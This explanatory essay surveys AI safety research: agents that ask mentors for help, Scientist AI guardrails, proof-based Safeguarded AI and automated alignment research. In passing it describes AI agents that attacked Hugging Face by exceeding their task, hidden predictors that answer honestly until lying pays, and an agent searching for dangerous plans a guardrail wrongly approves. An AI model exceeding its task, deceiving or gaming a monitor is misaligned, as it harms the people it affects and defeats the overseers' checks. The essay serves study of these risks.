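Imitators and quantilizers are least reliable in situations where nobody has shown them what to do. An agent could instead recognize such situations and ask a *mentor*, a trusted person who shows it what they would do. Under certain assumptions, an agent that does this can become almost as safe as its mentor while asking less and less often.

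### Why ordinary learning theory permits fatal mistakes

Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors that look the same. One leads to a room where it earns a point in every round from then on, and the other leads to a room where it earns nothing. It can't leave either room, and it can learn which door is which only by opening one. However clever it is, it has an even chance of ending up in the room where it earns nothing.

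Learning theorists usually judge an agent by its *regret*, the gap between the reward it earned and what a better *policy*, or rule for choosing an action in every situation, would have earned. An algorithm succeeds by this standard if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. An agent that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million rounds does well, because it has gone wrong only 0.1 percent of the time. Most algorithms with such a guarantee essentially try everything and keep what works. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) object that this is acceptable only if no single mistake does too much harm, and that a surgical robot, for example, should not try everything.

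Theorists have mostly avoided the problem of the doors by assuming that the agent can always get back to where it was, or that somebody resets it from time to time. Others measure regret by comparing the agent with the better policy only from the agent's present position. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent behind the fatal door is doing perfectly by that measure, because no other action would earn it more reward. The same measure could assign zero regret to an AI from the day after it killed everyone.

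### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell's agent instead tries to maximize its chance of getting through all the rounds without a catastrophe. This is the product of the chances that its action in each round avoids catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. By "catastrophe" they mean any harm that nobody can repair, including a car crash or a serious medical error, so their term covers much more than ruin.

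An agent with a 0.999 chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, chance of avoiding it through 1,000 rounds, even though its average chance per round is still 0.999. To have a 99 percent chance of getting through all 1,000, it would need to keep the risk in each round to about one in 100,000. Over a million rounds, the risk in each would have to be about one in 100 million.

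The agent's regret is therefore the mentor's chance of getting through the whole run minus the agent's chance. Plaut and colleagues want this regret to approach zero as the planned run gets longer. This is possible, even though a longer run has more rounds in which something can go wrong, because the agent knows the length in advance and can be more careful in every round when the run is long.

The agent never sees the chance of a catastrophe, because in real life people find out only whether one happened. It learns only by asking the mentor, and when it asks, it takes the mentor's action. The share of rounds in which it asks also has to approach zero, because an agent that asked every time would be as safe as the mentor but save the mentor no work.

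### When a limited number of questions is not enough

The agent needs a way to apply the mentor's answers to situations it has not asked about. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, which means that if the agent copies the mentor's action from a similar situation, it is nearly as safe as if it took the right action. The added risk is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the two situations.

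They prove that this is not enough in general. If the share of rounds in which an agent asks for help shrinks toward zero, then in some environments the agent will almost certainly cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor would certainly avoid one.

For example, suppose the situations are points on a line from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and the other has a risk that rises from zero at the edges of the section to one in 20,000 in the middle. A separate coin toss decides which action is safe in each section, so an answer about one section doesn't help the agent predict the others.

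The agent faces a million rounds, with situations chosen at random, and asks 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and guesses wrong in about half of them, so it takes about 450,000 wrong actions. Each one is almost certainly harmless on its own, with an average risk of one in 40,000, but together they reduce the agent's chance of getting through the run to less than one in 70,000.

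### When the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn

The agent fails in this example because the mentor's policy has no pattern. The second result of Plaut and colleagues covers mentors whose policies do have one. They give an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking both approach zero under these assumptions:

- The mentor follows a fixed policy, is always available and answers before the agent acts.
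- The agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and the class is simple enough to learn.
- Local generalization holds, so an action that was safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one.
- The agent sees everything relevant about its situation and can measure how far it is from earlier ones.
- The agent chooses from a finite list of actions.

"Simple enough to learn" means that the class of policies the mentor might be following has a finite *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible pattern of answers. Suppose the mentor of a self-driving car brakes whenever an obstacle is nearer than some fixed distance, and the agent does not know the distance. The possible policies differ only in that distance, and none of them brakes for a far obstacle but ignores a nearer one, so the VC dimension is one. Given a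 finite VC dimension, the algorithm works if the situations are not too concentrated in any small region.

The proof requires that condition on the situations because an adversary could otherwise keep choosing distances closer and closer to the mentor's threshold and fool the agent each time. The condition is unnecessary if the class has a finite *Littlestone dimension*, meaning that even such an adversary could force only a limited number of mistakes on the best learner. The braking class has an infinite Littlestone dimension.

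The algorithm gives a weight to each candidate policy. At random moments it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently. In each round it picks a policy according to these weights, then looks for an earlier situation close to the present one in which the mentor, when asked, took the action this policy recommends. If it finds one, it takes the action; otherwise it asks the mentor.

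The weights keep the number of mistakes down, and the search for a similar case limits the harm from each. For example, if the agent makes 500 mistakes in a run and each adds at most one in a million to the risk, together they add at most 0.05 percentage points. The agent doesn't need to know how quickly risk grows with distance.

### Getting something done as well

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may achieve nothing. Plaut, Zhu and Russell left open whether an agent could also earn a high reward when some actions are irreversible. A follow-up 2026 journal paper by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues shows that it can.

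In the follow-up, the agent's actions affect which situations it meets later, and it can never leave some of them because nobody resets it. Its regret compares a run by the mentor with a separate run by the agent from the same starting point. If the mentor takes the good door and the agent takes the fatal one, the agent loses a point in nearly every round. Plaut and colleagues prove that the average loss per round and the rate of asking can both approach zero. They knew of two earlier proofs of this kind, but both required a finite number of situations, so that an agent with enough time could ask about every one.

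The agent uses the same algorithm as before. If each of its actions leads to nearly the same next situations as the mentor's would, the agent will mostly end up in situations the mentor might also have reached. It then loses little from being in the wrong situation or taking the wrong action there.

A guarantee about average reward would be weak protection on its own, because an agent that killed everyone in the last one percent of its run could still earn 99 percent of the reward. But the algorithm is the same, so the guarantee about the total chance of catastrophe still holds.

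The larger problem is that the agent's need for help declines slowly. In the follow-up's formula, the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help shrinks in proportion to 1/T^(1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of rounds and *n* is the number of measurements needed to describe a situation. The table leaves out the formula's constants.

| Measurements per situation | Rounds before the agent asks only 10% of the time |
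|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 100 million |
| 10 | 10²² |
| 100 | 10²⁰² |

At a billion rounds per second, 10²² rounds would take more than 300,000 years. These figures come from an upper limit, and a real agent might need far fewer questions. Plaut and colleagues say that starting the agent with a stock of examples could greatly improve the rate. They also admit the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

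### An agent that assumes the worst

Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* describes an agent that decides when to ask by using a large collection of *world models* rather than by comparing situations. Each model predicts what will happen after any sequence of actions, and the agent gives more weight to those that have predicted well so far. It then selects the models with the most weight until they cover a set share of the total, such as 95 percent, and judges every plan by the worst result that any selected model predicts.

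Suppose three models have weights of 70, 26 and 4 percent. An agent that is 95 percent pessimistic uses the first two. One plan would earn 0.9 according to the first model and 0.1 according to the second, while another would earn 0.6 according to both. The first plan has the better average, but the agent picks the second because its worst case is better.

The agent also has models of its mentor. In each round it picks one model of the mentor and one of the world at random, according to their weights, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. If that estimate exceeds the worst case for the agent's own plan by more than a random margin, the agent lets the mentor act. It also lets the mentor act whenever every plan has a worst case of zero.

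Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run this agent does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of asking for help approaches zero. It can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads earns twice as much as tails, the agent learns to favour heads, while a pure imitator would keep choosing tails half the time.

Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never cause it unless the mentor has done so first. The designers don't have to define the event or be able to recognize it. Human extinction has never happened, so this guarantee fits the goal of notkilleveryoneism unusually well.

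The proof uses a copy of the true world model, altered to predict zero reward forever once the event happens. Nothing observed before the event can be evidence against the copy, as with the altered models that defeat the penalty for departing from an imitator. If the agent is pessimistic enough to include the copy among the models it considers, every plan that causes the event has a worst case of zero, so the agent avoids such plans.

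The guarantee requires the agent's collection to include the true world model, and the models must have enough computing power to work out whether an action would cause the event. The agent may also need to be extremely pessimistic. Its chance of failure is at most (1 − β)/(cw), where β is the share of the total weight that the agent considers, *w* is the starting weight of the true model, and *c* is the weight of the altered copy as a fraction of *w*. If *w* and *c* are both one in a thousand, a 99 percent guarantee requires the agent to consider models that cover 99.999999 percent of the weight. Letting the mentor act for a long time at the start would help, since the true model would gain weight.

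This caution applies to good events too. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid extinction will also probably avoid any other unprecedented event whose altered copy has at least as much weight, which could include the first cure for a disease. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent will probably see no use in causing such an event. This removes a motive for seizing power, but also one for inventing anything unprecedented. A mentor could cause such an event first, but only if the mentor knows how.

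### Experiments on when to ask

These proofs assume that the agent can tell when it needs help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption in CoinRun, a video game where the player has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, so the agent learned to run to the right. In the test the coin could be anywhere, and the agent often jumped over it and kept running.

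The researchers let the agent ask for help from a second AI, which they had trained under the test conditions. They tested several rules for when to ask, each on 1,000 versions of the game. Asking helped under every rule. But when the agent asked because it was unsure which action to take, it usually did so at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked clearly better, and about as well as the best method for detecting unusual scenes.

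To find out why, the researchers trained two more systems to decide when to ask, this time under the test conditions. The one that received the screen image asked 11.4 percent of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The other, which received only the agent's internal representation of the scene, asked 6.1 percent of the time with a coin present and 13.4 percent without one, mostly near ledges. The agent's network had apparently never learned to represent the coin, because the agent could win in training by running right, so no rule based on the network's uncertainty could have detected that the coin had moved.

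In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison of 23 methods in 19 environments, including video games, mazes and a simulated robot arm. They trained more than 2,600 policies for deciding whether the agent or the expert should act. The agent had no contact with the expert during training and faced unfamiliar tasks in the test. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking for help at random again did surprisingly well. In 10 of the 19 environments, a system trained under the test conditions did much better than the best practical method.

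The researchers left out environments where they could not imitate the test conditions well enough to choose between policies, so the results may look somewhat better than they should. All the experts were computer programs, which never get tired or careless.

Random asking does well in these games partly because early advice puts the agent on a good path, and partly because a failure ends only one game. It would be poor protection against a single fatal step, because an agent that asks in a random tenth of rounds has a 90% chance of taking that step without asking.

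### Whether the assumptions would hold for a dangerous AI

The mentor in these proofs only has to act, not judge the agent's plans. This helps because, as Cohen and Hutter note, a mentor may fail to recognize a plan that leads to disaster even if they would never have come up with it themselves. A mentor who doesn't understand a situation can often choose to do nothing, which is safe for an AI that writes software but not for one in the middle of an operation. Plaut, Zhu and Russell think people should perhaps avoid applications where no mentor is almost always safe.

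The mentor also has to answer questions as fast as the agent asks them. An agent that takes a million actions a day and asks for help with one percent of them would ask 10,000 questions. If each takes a minute to answer, that is a full day's work for about 21 people, and tired people make mistakes that the agent would learn.

Measuring similarity is a harder problem. Plaut and colleagues discuss X-rays showing spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres, which usually mean about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, a good measure of similarity would have to treat the two spots as very different. Likewise, one more password might give an AI the ability to take over a data centre. Its situation would look almost the same as before, but an action that had been harmless could now be fatal. The agent has to recognize that this small change matters, and Plaut and colleagues call perfect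 detection of unfamiliar situations a major open problem.

The proofs also apply only to a system that runs the algorithm. Companies build their agents from neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, and nobody has shown that such training produces anything equivalent. Even an agent that knows it should ask for help may not do so. Better detection of unfamiliar situations would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they knew they were going beyond their task.

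No one could run the algorithms at a useful scale, either. The one by Plaut, Zhu and Russell keeps a weight for each policy in a list that approximates the whole class. If the class has a VC dimension of 10, each situation is described by one number and the algorithm runs for a million rounds, their upper bound on the list's length is about 10⁵⁶ policies. A modern neural network can represent a far more complicated class of policies. Cohen and Hutter say their agent is practical only if its collection of world models is very simple.

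### Whether asking would protect people from other AI

If all the assumptions hold, these agents would avoid ruin nearly as reliably as their mentors, and the pessimistic agent would avoid it with whatever probability its designers choose. The guarantees are strong because they cover unforeseen dangers, but so far they apply only to idealized agents that nobody can build.

Even if an agent reliably asked for help before irreversible steps, it would do little about the danger from other people's systems. Plaut and colleagues guarantee that their agent does about as well as its mentor, so it would let people do more of what they can already do. The pessimistic agent might do somewhat better, but it would avoid the kind of unprecedented action that could stop every dangerous project. Rival developers could also get faster results by building agents that don't ask for help.

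Governments could reduce the risk from many AI systems by making every developer require its agents to ask for help before irreversible steps. Governments could start with steps that people can list in advance, such as publishing code or sending money, and require software outside the AI to block these until a person approves, so the AI wouldn't have to recognize that it needed help. But a capable agent might find a step that isn't on the list or a way around the block, and somebody would still have to stop developers who ignored the rule.

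## AI that predicts or proves instead of acting

An agent that asks for help still acts on its own most of the time, and people are safe only if it recognizes when to ask. Two research programmes try to get useful work from powerful AI without letting it act on its own. In Scientist AI, the system only estimates how likely things are. In Safeguarded AI, an AI may design a controller or software, but nobody uses the design until a separate program has checked a proof that the design is safe.

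### How Scientist AI would answer a question

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed an AI that explains what it observes and has no aims of its own. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist and Turing Award winner, founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build it.

The system has two parts. The *world model* produces theories about what causes what and weights them by simplicity and fit to the data, as the ideal imitator does with its models of a person. The *inference machine* answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions.

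Suppose an engineer asks whether opening a valve will cause an explosion. Under a theory with 60 percent of the weight, the chance is 0.1 percent, and under a theory with the other 40 percent, it is 20 percent. The inference machine answers about 8 percent. A system that kept only the first theory would answer 0.1 percent, and the engineer would probably open the valve. Bengio and colleagues say ordinary training often produces this overconfidence, because a network that uses only one of several equally good explanations scores as well as one that uses them all.

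No computer could list every theory, so a neural network would have to approximate the average. Training might miss a good theory. So far, researchers have tried these methods only on short theories in particular fields.

Scientist AI would also try to explain why people wrote a given sentence, whereas a chatbot first learns to predict what people write. The truth of the sentence would be one possible explanation. A thousand web pages might praise a hair tonic, but they are hardly any evidence that it works if its sellers would have written them anyway. The system could then learn from people's writing without taking on their beliefs or aims.

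### Why it might not seek power

Bengio and colleagues think an AI needs intelligence, ways to affect the world, and goals to be a dangerous agent. Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it could only output probabilities, and its training should give it no goals.

The last claim depends on how developers score the system. A forecaster rewarded for being right about later events could improve its score by making the world more predictable. Scientist AI would learn from a fixed set of data that allows only one correct probability for each question. Nothing that happened after it answered would change its score, so training would not favour answers that influence people. It would also start afresh with each question, with no memory for keeping a plan.

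As with an imitator, training might still produce a hidden agent that answers honestly until lying pays. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which Bengio and fifteen colleagues published in July 2026, gives a formal argument that this is unlikely. They consider disasters that would require many coordinated errors, such as rating a long series of dangerous steps as safe. They prove that

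chance of getting a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

The definition of R groups all possible predictors by their scores in training. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training begins, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

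The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions, so the argument depends on the reasons for thinking R and C are small. R should be small because coordinated errors rarely happen by luck. If a disaster needs 30 wrong answers and a random predictor has a 10 percent chance of giving each one, it gives all 30 about once in 10³⁰ tries. C should be small because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers, so training does not directly favor dangerous ones.

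The case for a small C is weaker. A neural network doesn't learn each answer separately, so a single flaw, such as underrating dangers that people seldom write about, could make all 30 answers wrong. The researchers accept that training could accidentally favour dangerous predictors in a way like this. They expect the effect to be small but have not measured it in a real system.

The researchers count a predictor as safe if it recognizes the dangers that its data reveal, so a danger missing from the data can still kill people. The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes that need no coordination, misuse, agents that people build around the predictor, or several predictors interacting. The researchers list requirements for the step that separates claims from facts, but don't give a finished method for it. They also concede that the network might hold knowledge it can't express in words.

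### Three uses for honest probabilities

One use for Scientist AI is in scientific research, where it could look for experiments that help distinguish between theories, and people would carry them out. Suppose two theories of a disease are equally likely. An experiment with a 90 percent chance of success under both theories wouldn't help distinguish between them. If the chance were 90 percent under one theory and 10 percent under the other, the experiment would provide about half a bit of information, which is half of what it takes to settle the question.

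Another use is to help people work out whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent, and how. An untrustworthy AI given the same job might hide a back door in the agent's design.

The most immediate use of Scientist AI is as a guardrail on other AI systems. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action causes harm, and software would block the action if the estimate was above a set limit. Bengio and colleagues would first adapt existing language models for this job, and later replace them with a system that had never learned to imitate people.

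An agent might look for actions that the guardrail misjudges, much as the silent teacher found a pattern that its original model had not quite ruled out. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one dangerous plan in a million. An agent that ignored the guardrail when choosing its plans would rarely get a dangerous one approved. But an agent that could think of ten million dangerous plans and predict which ones the guardrail would wrongly approve would have about ten to choose from.

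Bengio and colleagues propose that the guardrail reason for longer about doubtful cases and reject requests that rest on nearly impossible assumptions. Bengio told The Guardian that the guardrail must be "at least as smart" as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. LawZero would therefore need to keep up with the companies that build the agents.

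### What LawZero has built and raised

LawZero's main results so far are theoretical. Its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes proposed experiments to test the assumptions of the July safety argument. LawZero also lists a study of existing models, which discusses whether a model could tell from the kind of random noise developers add to its network that it is in training.

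LawZero's funding has grown faster than its results. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025), LawZero began with 15 staff and $30 million, enough for about 18 months. Hemmadi's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* (2025) reported that a Gates Foundation grant had helped bring the total above US$35 million by August 2025. In July 2026 LawZero announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and testing the main parts of Scientist AI at scale.

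On 16 September 2026, Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to C$300 million. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* puts Canada's share at C$150 million and Germany's at €100 million (slightly more than C$160 million). LawZero plans to spend the money on researchers, an office in Berlin and its own computing centre in Canada (LawZero, 2026).

### What a proof about an electricity grid would show

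*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a family of designs with three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier must provide a proof, or a comparable numerical guarantee, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The British research funding agency ARIA has run a programme on this approach, Safeguarded AI, since 2024, and Dalrymple was its first director.

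ARIA suggests balancing an electricity grid as a possible application. The current in Britain's grid alternates at 50 cycles per second, and this frequency drops when people use more power than the generators supply. An AI might design a controller for a set of large batteries, with a specification that requires the frequency to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 cycles per second.

In an invented and very simple world model, the batteries halve any deviation each second, while sudden changes in supply and demand shift the frequency by at most 0.2. If *x* is the deviation now, then

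deviation one second later ≤ 0.5*x* + 0.2.

If *x* is at most 0.5, the next deviation is at most 0.45, which is still within the limit. The same reasoning applies to every later second, so a grid that starts within the limit stays within it. This proof covers every sequence of disturbances the model allows, whereas simulations could test only some of them.

A real controller might be a neural network, and nobody could write such a short proof for one. An AI could instead search for a *certificate*, a mathematical object that is hard to find but much easier to check. In the example, the certificate is the range from 49.5 to 50.5. Once somebody suggests it, one line of arithmetic confirms that the frequency can't leave it. A small, trusted program would check the certificate, so engineers wouldn't have to trust the AI.

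The proof covers only the model of the grid. If a power station and an undersea cable failed in the same second and shifted the frequency by 0.4, the deviation could reach 0.65 even though the proof was correct. The same could happen if the batteries ran flat or a hacker falsified the readings. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann suggests comparing readings with the model while the system runs, and having a backup controller that could take over if they stop matching.

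The specification can also be wrong. A controller allowed to disconnect customers could keep the frequency steady by cutting off a whole city whenever demand rose. As AI does more of the proving, people have to concentrate on checking the specification and the assumptions in the model.

### How ARIA changed its plan

One political aim of ARIA's original plan was to build agreement that people should run powerful AI only behind a *gatekeeper*, which lets through only verified outputs. ARIA would do this by showing that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees.

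In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialized AI for this work. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities. The £18 million set aside for that training went to tools for writing and checking proofs. Dalrymple later became an adviser, and Nora Ammann succeeded him as director.

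In a new plan from May 2026, Ammann says that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme, which ends in late 2027, now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a firewall, proven correct, that would protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

An earlier American military programme showed that this could work. Its verified software, including software on a helicopter, withstood prolonged attacks by expert testers. But the effort needed to prove software correct has usually grown much faster than the software's size, and ARIA hopes AI can change this.

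### Why machine-checked mathematics works so well

This kind of checking has worked most clearly in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a small program checks every step. OpenAI warned that results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

Mathematicians can accept a proof that Lean has checked without trusting the AI that wrote it or knowing its aims. Dalrymple makes a similar point about verified software, which is that an AI can cheat on tests by handling only the tested cases, but a proof has to cover every case.

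People still have to make sure the formal statement means what they intended. Someone who wants a proof that every even number above two is the sum of two primes might accidentally write a statement that only covers even numbers up to a million. Lean would accept a correct proof of that statement. But an expert can find this mistake by reading the statement, and once the statement is right, nothing that happens in the world can make the theorem false.

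It's harder to check that an action is safe than that a proof is correct. Engineers can prove that a program sends an email only to the addresses on a list, but whether the email hurts anyone depends on what the readers do with it. Any proof about what readers will do would start from assumptions about people, and Lean can't check whether those are true. An AI can also try a million proofs and keep the one that works, because a failed proof does no damage, but nobody could let it learn by trial and error which actions kill everyone.

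### When users turn a predictor into an agent

Bengio and colleagues concede that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent, deliberately or by accident. The user would ask what someone pursuing a certain goal should do next, do it, report what happened and ask again. A short program could automate these steps, supplying the goal and the memory that the predictor lacks.

They propose having another copy of Scientist AI block dangerous questions and answers, and say that laws and treaties are also necessary. The check works only while the people running the system want it to. Someone who stole a copy could remove the check and would have a very good planner without having to build one. A more accurate predictor is more dangerous when misused, even if accuracy makes it more honest.

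### When a prediction changes what happens

Predictions can also influence events. Suppose an AI publishes the chance that a bank will fail. If the published figure is 5 percent, customers leave their money in, and the chance really is 5 percent. If the figure is 90 percent, they rush to withdraw their money, and the chance really is 90 percent. Both predictions are accurate, so accuracy doesn't determine which one the AI gives, and an AI with hidden aims could choose the one that suits it.

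Bengio and colleagues would instead ask the AI what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer. That question has only one correct answer, perhaps 5 percent, and the AI can't gain anything by distorting it. A second copy of the AI could then judge whether publishing the answer would do harm. The disadvantage is that the answer assumes nobody reads it, so it may not hold if the bank's customers do.

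*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* has ordinary software choose between predictions that would each come true if made, using rules that people have written and can inspect. This answers the worry about hidden aims well, but it leaves a great deal of power with whoever writes the rules, especially if millions of people rely on the predictions.

### Whether any model could support a proof of survival

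*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model of the world doesn't have to be complete, in response to the objection that none is. The model can leave out effects that don't matter to the specification, so a model of a power grid can omit weather too far away to affect it. It must include every effect that does matter and, where feasible, overstate the possible effects rather than understate them.

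A model can also include its own margin of error. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) points to research in which AI systems learn models whose simplifications have a measurable error. If the grid model could be wrong by up to 0.04 cycles per second, the largest possible deviation would rise from 0.45 to 0.49 and the proof would still work, but with an error of up to 0.06 it would fail. Engineers can measure the error only under conditions they have seen, however, and accurate predictions alone are not enough. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, points out that mistakes in observing, remembering or planning can also lead to unsafe decisions.

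Human survival is a much harder case because almost anything could affect it. A superintelligence might kill people with a technology nobody has thought of, or persuade somebody to do it. A model that overstated these possibilities would classify nearly every message to a person as potentially fatal, so the verifier would approve almost nothing. A proof of this kind is plausible for a system that can only adjust some batteries, but a system with so few options is unlikely to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI.

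### How to say what counts as harm

Bengio and colleagues say it seems impossible to formally define the line between right and wrong behaviour without listing every case. Their guardrail would therefore consider several readings of a safety rule and block an action that would probably break any plausible one.

Suppose a hospital's rule is "do not endanger patients", and an agent proposes cancelling 200 routine appointments to free doctors for an emergency. The plan might have a 0.1 percent chance of breaking the rule if the rule covers only direct injuries, but a 30 percent chance if it also covers illnesses that doctors find too late because of the cancellations. A cautious guardrail would block the plan, but patients in the emergency could then die. The 2026 design partly deals with this by comparing the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it.

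Notkilleveryoneism's narrow goal makes it easier to specify what a guardrail should prevent. Under the 2026 safety argument, designers can choose which event to guard against, and "fewer than seven billion people are alive" is far clearer than "somebody has suffered harm". But the guardrail would have to recognize the early steps towards that event, and an AI could take control without hurting anybody and kill people years later. Designers would also need to block any action that gives an AI power people can't take back, which is much harder to define than a number of deaths.

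A limit on each action is not enough either, because small risks add up over many actions, as they do for a quantilizer.

### Whether either programme would protect people from other AI

If LawZero's assumptions hold and it can build an accurate Scientist AI, that predictor would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself. This claim is significant because the system might know more than any person, but nobody has yet tested the claim on such a system.

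Even if Scientist AI is safe, other people could still build dangerous agents. A guardrail could make an agent safer, but only if its developer installs it. Companies have some reason to do so, since they don't want their products breaking into other companies' computers. But a developer might leave the guardrail out to save time or money, so governments would have to require guardrails and enforce the rule. Bengio and colleagues also think humanity may need a safe superintelligent agent to defend itself against a rogue one. Scientist AI might help people design that agent, but they would then have to trust something that acts and has goals, which raises the same difficulties as a pivotal act.

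A system that Safeguarded AI verifies would avoid the failures its specification rules out, as long as the world behaves in ways the model covers. This might be enough to avoid ruin with a battery controller, which can do so little. Nobody has a specification or a world model that would make such a proof meaningful for a general superintelligence.

ARIA intended the gatekeeper to address the risk from AI built by others, but it no longer expects governments to agree on it in time. Its new work on cybersecurity is less ambitious but doesn't require every AI developer to cooperate. RAND's researchers concluded that an AI would need control over physical systems to cause extinction by the methods they studied, and verified software could make that control harder to get. Such software would protect a power station equally well against a careless company's AI agent and a hostile government's,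 but it would not stop an AI from persuading an employee to grant it access.

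## Having AI systems do the alignment research

Bengio hopes that a predictor without goals will help people design a safe superintelligent agent. The large AI companies hope to get the same help from the agents they already have. Today's systems are too weak to kill everyone, so people can use them to make the next, somewhat stronger systems safe. Those systems would then do the same for their successors, and so on up to superintelligence. People would never have to align a superintelligence by themselves, but they would need a first system they could trust to do the research and a way to notice when a later step went wrong.

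### From Superalignment to the plans of 2026

OpenAI adopted this plan on 5 July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team had four years to solve the core technical problems. OpenAI admitted that it had no way to control a superintelligence, because its existing methods relied on human supervisors, who could not reliably judge the work of something much smarter than themselves. The team would therefore build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it on a vast scale. It planned to have AI help people evaluate other AI, to automate the search for bad behaviour and its causes inside the network, and to train misaligned models on purpose to see whether its tests caught them.

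OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. Half a dozen people who knew the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it received far less. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Quartz reported that OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its work to other groups. The programme had lasted ten months of a planned 48, so its end is weak evidence about whether the idea works.

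Some of its people took the idea to Anthropic. Fortune (2024) listed Jan Hendrik Kirchner among the safety researchers who had left OpenAI by that August. He and Leike later helped write *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic study in which AI agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. They wrote that alignment has far more promising directions than people to pursue them.

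Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether language models could help to align themselves. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) says safety research has to keep pace because AI has begun to build its own successors. In *The Curve Bends You*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticizes the laboratories' plan, which he describes as fixing the ordinary faults of present models and then having those models do the alignment work and "figure it all out". He thinks alignment is one of the hardest things for an AI to get right, even if it means well, and that mistakes grow as each system passes them to the next.

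There may not be much time to find out who is right. In *AI #193*, Zvi quotes Anthropic's warning, in a filing for a share sale, that AI may "imminently" and dramatically accelerate its own progress.

### Ten known failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested the plan on alignment work that a computer can score. They chose ten failures that researchers had already studied widely and that a model on the market might plausibly show:

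- agreeing with a user's false belief (*sycophancy*);
- obeying a harmful request in disguise (a *jailbreak*);
- following instructions hidden in a document (*prompt injection*);
- seeking power;
- deceiving people;
- making claims that a source does not support;
- social bias;
- violating privacy;
- exploiting a flaw in the way a task is scored (*reward hacking*);
- concealing uncertainty.

Five agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, and wrote a short paper about it before it could see any results. It then trained a small open model for about half an hour and shared its code and score with the other four. The rules forbade copying the behaviour of a stronger model or using any test questions, and a second AI checked the code for both.

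Each failure had three to five public tests. Chen and colleagues scored a method on each test by how much it closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score, so raising a score from 60 to 80 out of 100 closed half the gap. They combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together, so a method that closed half the gap on two tests and none on the third scored zero, though its ordinary average would have been 33 percent. They also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

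The agents reduced all ten failures. For each one, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further trials kept their advantage on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also nearly always did better in Petri, which puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Agents that trained against only one test did not find a method that carried over to others.

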